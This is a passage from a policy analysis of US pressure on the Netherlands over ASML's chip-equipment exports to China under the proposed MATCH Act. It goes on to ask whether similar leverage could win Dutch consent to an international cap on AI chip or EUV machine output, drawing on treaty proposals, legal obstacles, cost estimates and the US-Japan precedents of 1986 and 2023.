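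Progress then stalled for unrelated reasons. Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, and on 23 July the Senate withdrew the motion to begin debate, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In August American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep the MATCH Act in the final bill. American Compass describes the Senate's text as stronger than the one the House committee approved.

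On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the bill was still tied to the defence legislation, which Congress hoped to pass by the end of the year. But Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said the bill was too broad, needed amendment and might be delayed until 2027. He still expected enough support for some further restriction.

### How much could ASML lose?

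Press estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. The newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad said in June that the machines covered by the bill make up about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue for 2026. ASML forecasts the same share for all its sales to China.

JPMorgan's estimate is about half as large, at 10% of ASML's 2028 revenue, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. This estimate is probably closer to the actual loss. The higher figures treat nearly all Chinese business as lost, but ASML could still supply existing foreign-owned factories in China and might sell more machines elsewhere. The Dutch trade minister warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, but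 this is also a worst case, since the House and Senate texts both exempt those factories.

### Why the Netherlands joined Pax Silica

On 23 June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington to lobby against the MATCH Act. On the same visit he signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce reliance on China. Its members already included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia.

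The Netherlands had attended the December 2025 launch but not signed. According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, the government waited until it could act with its European partners, and the European Commission joined on the same day. The cabinet also hoped that appearing to be a reliable technology partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

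The Dutch could consistently join while opposing the bill, because they were willing to cooperate with Washington on supply chains but objected to Congress deciding what ASML could export. Signing did not require them to stop any sales, so it is weak evidence of how much they would give up for the alliance. It also did not persuade the bill's supporters, who had attached the bill to the Senate's defence legislation within a month.

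### The Dutch and European response

By November the Dutch government thought the bill might soon become law. In a parliamentary debate on 26 November, Sjoerdsma said the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands would "not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He objected to the bill's reach into other countries and said it would also harm chip industries elsewhere in Europe. His first priority was to get it removed from the defence bill, according to *Roundup* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

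If that failed, he would ask the US administration not to enforce the law (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The administration might be sympathetic. CSIS thinks the bill conflicts with the White House's wish for calmer relations with China, and a European official said the White House had described it as purely an initiative of Congress. But all three published texts require officials to issue the rules, so the administration could more easily delay the rules than ignore them.

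Ten members of parliament pushed in the same direction on 27 November, submitting a motion that asked the government to urge the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. Sjoerdsma raised the matter at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them unilaterally. Major EU countries also backed the Dutch, and Brussels was preparing for a possible trade confrontation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). Sjoerdsma planned to return to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December.

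This is far more European support than the Dutch had in 2023. One possible countermeasure is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU's law against economic pressure. The MATCH Act would fit the law's definition of coercion better than the 2023 rule did, because Congress would openly be using trade restrictions to make allied governments change their policies. But the Commission's investigation could use up most of the 150 days.

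### Why a stronger threat may win less consent

The bill in Congress would make US action almost certain, yet the Dutch have resisted this demand more openly than the vaguer one of 2022. Domestic politics and distrust of Trump explain part of that resistance, and the bill's terms may also explain some of it.

When the Dutch listed the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i in 2024, they lost few sales beyond those US rules already blocked, and they regained the right to decide on licence applications. The MATCH Act offers much less in return for consent, because the Dutch would have to refuse almost every application, and US officials would restore their own rules if the Dutch became more lenient.

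In the model, the MATCH Act brings *p*, the chance of US action, close to 1. Dutch controls would need the same practical effect as US ones, so the sales lost are about the same either way and cancel out. The Dutch should therefore consent only if *D*, the value of making the licensing decisions themselves, is greater than *C*, the retaliation and blame that consent would bring. With the earlier values of 20 for *D* and 16 for *C*, they should still consent. If *D* falls to 5 because there is almost nothing left to decide, they should refuse and let Washington take responsibility.

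The model leaves out some reasons for the Netherlands to give in. China might punish the Netherlands even if Washington imposed the rules, and US officials might retaliate against a refusal with tariffs or other measures. Dutch resistance could also be a bargaining position, as it may have been in 2022. If Congress passes a narrower law with a longer deadline, the Dutch government may well adopt some of its terms.

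But concessions have not brought the Dutch a lasting settlement. They extended their controls in April 2025, after Washington had exempted them by name from most of its December 2024 rules. The House committee's text lists removing such exemptions as one way to act against an ally that does not comply with the new demands. Tan points to a further grievance, that the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chips, which chipmakers produce with the EUV machines that ASML may not sell there. Dutch ministers therefore have reason to doubt that accepting another restriction would end the demands, or that Washington would accept a similar loss for its own companies. No US administration can remove that doubt by promising to ask for nothing more, because Congress can still pass a law that imposes new demands.

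## Would the same means win consent to a cap on AI chip output?

The restrictions the Dutch have adopted since 2019 keep certain machines from Chinese chipmakers but leave ASML free to sell as many as it can elsewhere. An output cap would limit how many AI chips, or how many of the machines needed to make them, could be produced, whoever the buyer is. To enforce a cap on machines, the Dutch government would have to turn away orders from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The detailed proposals for such a cap come from researchers and campaigners who want to slow the development of dangerous AI.

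### Two places to set the limit

Governments could limit chip output directly by agreeing on how much AI hardware each chipmaker may produce in a year and sending inspectors to check the factories. The limit would have to count computing power and not just chips, because designers could otherwise make each chip more powerful. The consent of Taiwan and South Korea would matter most. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors in Taiwan, and two of the three companies that make the fast memory for those processors are South Korean.

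Alternatively, governments could limit the lithography machines. The Netherlands could license a fixed number of EUV machines a year, or restrict the servicing of those already in use. Fewer governments would have to agree, since only ASML sells EUV machines, but this works slowly. Suppose chipmakers own 300 EUV machines, a round figure, and add 48 a year, the number ASML sold in 2025. After five years they would have 540. With half the sales they would have 420, only 22% fewer. Chipmakers could also switch some machines from phone chips to AI chips.

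Upgrades would weaken the limit further. In 2025, ASML upgraded a significant number of EUV machines at customers' factories, which raised the machines' output. So a cap on machines would have to cover upgrades too, as the Dutch controls of April 2025 do for immersion machines. Withholding service would reduce AI chip output faster, but it would also cut the supply of phone and computer chips.

### What researchers have proposed

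The most detailed text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, devote one article to chip production. An international agency would track every AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and plants it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Sales would follow these rules:

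- Member states could normally sell AI chips to each other.
- They could sell each other equipment for making AI chips only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus.
- They would normally refuse to sell either to anyone outside the treaty.

The Executive Council could also limit total annual production. The limit would allow countries to replace old chips and add some new ones, but would prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty. Scher and colleagues treat equipment more strictly than chips because an AI chip lasts only a few years, whereas a country that built up a chip industry as a member could leave and keep making chips.

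The council would start with two members, the United States and China. If the treaty counted EUV machines as equipment for making AI chips, ASML could not ship one to TSMC without the approval of both Washington and Beijing. The draft leaves that definition to an annex, and the definition matters because the same EUV machine can print both phone chips and AI chips. The council may admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands fits that description well but would have no right to a seat.

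A separate article would restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, so this article could worry the company as much as a limit on sales would.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China together to attract nearly all other states to the treaty. They suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure as rewards, and using economic sanctions where needed. Washington has used or could use similar means with the Dutch. But the article on chip production includes no compensation for producing countries' lost sales. It also doesn't address Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state and would probably not accept as a member. If Taiwan stayed outside, members would normally have to refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment, even though Taiwan makes most of the chips the treaty is about.

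Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe a simpler plan, a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. They argue that rival states could easily check whether cutting-edge factories had stopped. They write that one state might impose the pause alone as a last resort, and that this possibility could encourage rivals to coordinate. A threat of unilateral action played a similar part in the Dutch talks. But the paper does not explain which legal powers a state acting alone would use against factories in other countries.

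Most proposals for international AI agreements don't include a cap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight and find that only two include limits on chip production and export controls on chipmaking equipment. They think governments could halt production if they had to, because so few factories and suppliers exist, but they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists factory inspections and shared export controls among the options, but warns that such controls are hard to protect against a country that later breaks the agreement.

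Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give states a better reason to join. Only countries with approved AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Producers would lose some customers but could sell as much as they liked to the rest. Under a cap, access to chips would be an even more valuable reward, but there would be fewer chips to give out, and the producers would bear the cost.

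Belfield also points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Having so few suppliers makes a cap easier to enforce, but it also means a single unwilling country could block it.

### Who would lose under a cap

| | China controls | Limit on AI chips | Limit on EUV machines |
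|---|---|---|---|
| Who is denied | Chinese chipmakers | AI companies and data centres everywhere | Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and Europe |
| Who loses sales first | ASML and other toolmakers | TSMC, memory makers and chip designers such as Nvidia | ASML and its suppliers |
| Can the orders go elsewhere? | Partly, to factories outside China | No, if all producers take part | No |
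| China's likely position | Opposed, with threats of retaliation | Opposed unless the limit binds its rivals too | In favour, since it cannot buy the machines anyway |
| How easily can governments reverse it? | Easily, by approving licences | Fairly easily, while the factories exist | Slowly, if ASML's suppliers have shrunk |

The controls on China cost ASML less than they might have because factories elsewhere could make the chips that Chinese factories did not. In January 2023, Fortune reported that analysts expected new chip factories in the United States to help offset lost business in China. A cap would remove that offset because it is meant to stop factories in any country from making the restricted chips.

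China's position would change too. A limit on EUV machines alone would slow China's competitors but not China, so Washington would be unlikely to accept it unless China also limited its own chip production. If China took part, the Dutch would have less retaliation to fear. In the first example from the model of the Dutch choice, consent required an 80% chance of US action when the other costs of consenting, *C*, were 16. If China's participation reduced *C* to 4, a 70% chance would be enough. But a cap could also make *S′*, the model's term for sales lost by consenting, much larger.

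If ASML halved its EUV production, suppliers such as Zeiss might lay off specialists and close production lines that would take years to rebuild. Supporters of a cap may welcome that delay, because no country could quickly break the agreement and race ahead, but it also gives a Dutch minister a reason not to agree to the cut.

### What would halving EUV sales cost ASML?

ASML's *Form 6-K* (2026) lists 2025 sales of 48 EUV machines for €11.6 billion, an average of about €242 million each. If a cap had halved the number to 24, with the same mix of models, the same prices, and no change yet in service income, ASML would have lost €5.8 billion in sales, or 18% of its €32.7 billion total. Its sales to China that year, machines and service together, were about €9.5 billion.

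Halving EUV sales would have cut ASML's income from the first year, whereas its Chinese sales rose while the Dutch controls were in force. A halving appears to cost ASML less than losing all its Chinese sales would, but the controls never caused a loss that large.

The loss would also grow. In November 2024 ASML published three scenarios for 2030, with EUV sales of €22 billion, €26 billion and €32 billion. Half of those sales would be €11–16 billion a year, or at least a quarter of total sales in each scenario. These figures may be too low, because in July 2026 ASML forecast total sales of €43–45 billion for 2026, which already matches the €44 billion in its lowest scenario for 2030.

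Prices would probably rise, however, because ASML is the only seller and chipmakers would be competing for 24 machines. In 2025 ASML spent about 47 cents to make and deliver each euro's worth of machines. If that ratio holds for EUV, and if these costs fall in line with the number of machines, ASML's gross profit on EUV machines in 2025 was about €6.2 billion.

| Case, using 2025 figures | Sales lost | Share of total sales | Gross profit lost on EUV machines |
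|---|---|---|---|
| All sales to China | €9.5 billion | 29% | None |
| Half the EUV machines, same price | €5.8 billion | 18% | €3.1 billion |
| Half the EUV machines, price 50% higher | €2.9 billion | 9% | €0.2 billion |

A price increase of about 53% would restore all of ASML's gross profit. In practice ASML would need a larger increase, because it could not quickly halve the cost of its factories and staff. Still, a cap could shift much of its cost from ASML to its customers, and from them to AI companies. Denying sales to China doesn't shift the cost this way, because a chipmaker in Taiwan doesn't pay more for a machine when a Chinese chipmaker is barred from buying it.

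The government could also compensate ASML, but at unchanged prices the company would lose €3.1 billion of gross profit each year, more than the entire €2.51 billion Project Beethoven package, which runs to 2030.

### Could Washington use its export rules?

The Commerce Department can apply US rules on foreign-made goods, such as the FDPR, to any destination it chooses, so it could in principle require a US licence for every EUV machine going to Taiwan or South Korea. But these rules cover goods that leave the United States or move between other countries, not machines arriving in Arizona or Texas. To limit what Intel or TSMC installs in its American factories, Washington would need another legal power, and probably a new law.

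The US government could cap the number of EUV machines in the world more directly by licensing a fixed number of their light sources for export each year. Every EUV machine needs a light source from ASML's subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, so the cap would not require Dutch consent or a rule on foreign-made goods.

Washington has the means, but it seems very unlikely to use them. In October 2022 the US government accepted losses for its own toolmakers to hold back a rival. A cap would instead hold back Nvidia and the American AI companies that buy its chips. The nearest precedent is the Biden administration's January 2025 rule limiting the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could import. Even that rule exempted 18 close partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and the Trump administration dropped it in May before companies had to comply.

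A threat to impose a cap would be believable only if the US government had already decided to restrict its own companies. It might then also have better arguments to offer the Dutch, because it would be sharing the cost. Without that decision, the US could not use the threat that probably mattered most in 2024.

### Would the alliance help?

Dutch ministers could still be reluctant to refuse because their country depends on American protection. But the earlier arguments for export controls would not apply to a cap. The 2019 argument that good allies do not sell EUV machines to China is no reason to refuse one to TSMC or Intel. The Dutch defence ministry's 2020 advice also concerned weapons that China might build, whereas a cap would reduce the supply of AI chips to NATO members, including their armed forces.

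The Dutch would need to accept a new idea, that too many AI chips are dangerous even in friendly hands. Their intelligence services had been reporting on the danger from China for years. A US intelligence briefing could not easily convince them of a similar danger from AI in general, especially while American companies were buying as many chips as they could get.

### Would EU law allow a cap?

EUV machines are on the EU's common control list, so the Dutch government already decides on export licences for many destinations and would not need Article 9, the public-security power it used for the newer immersion machines. But a general EU authorisation covers most listed goods going to close partners such as the United States and Japan. The EU would probably have to amend that authorisation before the Dutch government could limit EUV sales there. Export rules also don't apply to sales inside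 the EU, so they would not limit sales to Intel's factory in Ireland, which uses EUV machines.

A government could argue that uncontrolled AI threatens public security. Fitting a cap into export licensing would be harder, because licensing decisions depend on the buyer and the use. Under a cap, officials might approve an order from TSMC in March and refuse an identical one in October only because the quota was full. To defend that refusal in court, the government would have to show that the total number of machines was dangerous, which is harder than showing that a particular factory supplies an army.

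An international agreement would help, because EU rules from 2015 allow the Commission to restrict exports to fulfil international commitments made by the EU or all its members. But this would move the decision from The Hague to Brussels, where the Commission would act on trade policy with the support of member governments. The United States could no longer settle the matter with the Dutch alone, as it did in 2023.

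World trade law is another obstacle. Leiden University's *Anna-Alexandra Marhold in Dutch newspaper NRC* (2023) reports trade lawyer Marhold's view that the restrictions on ASML's sales to China most likely conflict with World Trade Organization rules. Those rules generally forbid limits on the quantity of exports, with exceptions for security. A cap would treat all buyers alike, but it would still limit quantity. The security exception covers action under the United Nations Charter, so a Security Council resolution would make a cap much easier to defend legally, though the United States and China could each veto one.

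### Would ASML resist more strongly?

ASML has more to defend in EUV than it had in China. At the end of 2025, it had €38.8 billion in orders for machines, more than a year and a half of machine sales (ASML 2026). A cap that took effect quickly would force it to disappoint many of the customers who placed those orders. In 2025, ASML also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French AI developer, for a stake of about 11%. Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the EU should ease its AI rules to keep pace with the United States and Asia.

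ASML would also have stronger allies in opposing a cap. When it lobbied against the China controls, the customers who stood to lose were Chinese, and Dutch ministers had little reason to put those customers first. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*, South Korea accounted for 25% of ASML's machine sales in 2025, Taiwan for 22% and the United States for 12%. Samsung, TSMC, Intel and the AI companies they supply could lobby their own governments against a cap.

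Higher prices might soften ASML's opposition. If they preserved most of its profit, the company might prefer a predictable cap to repeated new restrictions. But a cap would end growth in its unit sales, and investors value ASML for its growth. ASML would also have reason to fear that customers would fund research into other ways of making chips.

### Japan's controls of 2023

Japan is a useful check on the Dutch case because it agreed to similar controls without being in NATO or the EU and without a company like ASML. In March 2023 it announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The requirements took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September. Japan's list covered immersion machines comparable to ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i from the start, while the Dutch added those two models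 a year after their first controls.

Japan also agreed to export controls, so neither NATO membership nor EU trade law can have been necessary for consent. Japan and the Netherlands both depended on American protection, faced possible US rules on their products and risked losing orders to each other if only one of them acted. Japan may have gone further on lithography because Nikon sold few immersion machines. It had more to lose in other equipment, where Tokyo Electron is a major supplier.

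The Japanese government presented its controls much as the Dutch did. CSIS reports that the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said they were not aimed at any one country and would have little effect on Japanese companies' earnings. The controls apply to all destinations, but Japan made licensing simpler for 42 friendly countries and territories, so they did little to limit sales to them. We can learn from the Japanese and Dutch controls how an ally can be persuaded to deny equipment to a rival, but very little about whether it would accept a cap on AI chip output.

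Japan's next move suggests that a cap would be harder to agree on. Alongside the controls, Nishimura promised more public money for Rapidus, a new company that plans to make advanced chips in Japan. The United States and the EU were also subsidising new factories, and CSIS put the value of the EU's plan at $47 billion. All three had paired export controls with efforts to make more chips at home. A cap on EUV machines would make them compete for a fixed supply, and a newcomer such as Rapidus would probably be the last to get any.

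### The US-Japan semiconductor agreement of 1986

An ally has accepted limits on its chip industry before. In the mid-1980s American chipmakers accused Japanese companies of selling memory chips below cost and of keeping foreign chips out of Japan. The US government opened cases that could have led to heavy duties, and in September 1986 Japan signed an agreement to avoid them. It promised to monitor the prices of its chip exports to the United States and other countries to prevent sales below cost. In a confidential letter it also recognised the American industry's hope that foreign companies would win more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years, about twice their share at the time.

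The agreement soon led to something close to a production limit, though it did not set one. In early 1987, Japan's trade ministry pressed chipmakers to produce fewer memory chips to keep prices up, relying on its influence over them rather than a formal order. The US still decided that Japan was not keeping its promises. That April, President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese electronic goods, and the last of the tariffs remained until 1991.

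The case shows that the threat of tariffs can win an ally's consent to limits on sales to everyone, not just to an enemy. In that respect, the limits were closer to a cap than anything the Dutch have agreed to. But the signed agreement did not satisfy Washington, which punished Japan within seven months. Japan's dependence on the United States for its defence did not prevent the dispute.

Memory chips became scarce and expensive in 1988, and Japanese producers earned large profits while American computer makers paid more. The high prices also helped Samsung and other Korean companies establish themselves in the memory business. A cap on AI chip output could likewise win over the producers it covers and give those outside it a strong reason to expand. EUV is better protected against newcomers than memory chips were, because only ASML sells the machines, but high prices would make it more worthwhile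 for China or anyone else to develop them.

The European Community also complained that Japan was raising the price of chips sold in Europe, and in 1988 a GATT panel agreed that this was an illegal restriction on exports. The panel counted the ministry's informal pressure as a restriction, so a government today could not avoid this problem by asking ASML to limit its sales voluntarily.

Tariffs would be a less precise tool against the Netherlands. A tariff on ASML's machines would mainly hurt chip factories in the United States, which have no other supplier. Washington could instead tax other Dutch goods, as Trump threatened to do over Greenland, but the Netherlands could expect the EU to respond, whereas Japan negotiated alone in 1986. American chipmakers also lobbied for the 1986 agreement because it promised them higher prices and a larger share of the Japanese market, while a cap would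 have few supporters in American industry.

### A Dutch proposal to restrict ASML's sales

In the summer of 2026, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten, a co-author of *How to Catch a GPU*, proposed in the newspaper De Volkskrant that the Netherlands use ASML's position on its own initiative. According to van Gerven's summary in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* (2026), ASML could sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that uphold the rule of law and whose AI development is "peaceful, democratically controlled, sustainable and safe". The proposal's main target was Elon Musk, who plans a huge chip factory in Texas called Terafab.

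The plan was a real prospect for ASML. Fouquet told Reuters he had been in contact with Musk about it, and Musk spoke at an ASML technology event that June. Some employees objected on internal forums, according to *Elon Musk cancelen is van de zotte*, a Wynia's Week column defending the visit.

The campaign group PauseAI had made a similar demand at a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam in December 2025. It wants ASML to supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent checks and require the same of their own customers. The last condition matters because TSMC makes chips for companies that develop frontier AI but does not develop it itself.

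Both proposals restrict who may buy ASML's machines but don't limit how many it may sell. If TSMC, Samsung and Intel met the conditions, they could buy the machines that Musk was refused, and the world would have just as many AI chips. Output would fall only if the large chipmakers did not meet the conditions or rejected them. The proposal would then cost ASML far more than losing one controversial customer.

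Van Gerven agrees that the concerns about AI are justified and that society is not preparing well enough for the risks. But he rejects the remedy and argues that only international agreements can meaningfully limit AI. His objection is strong, because a Dutch ban on sales to an American factory would reverse the usual roles. The Netherlands would be pressing the United States while still depending on it for light sources and military protection. Washington could halt EUV production by cutting off the supply of light sources, though American chipmakers would suffer too.

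Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, gives an example of American leverage. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks. A Dutch government that used ASML against American companies would have to expect similar measures.

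An international agreement and Dutch restrictions are compatible, however. Any agreement to limit chipmaking machines would need a Dutch licensing system to enforce it, and a Dutch government that had thought about the conditions in advance would have more influence in the negotiations. Its position would be strongest if it offered to restrict sales once other producing countries did the same. The offer would cost ASML nothing until those countries accepted, and it would give Washington and Beijing a reason to include the Netherlands when they set the limit.
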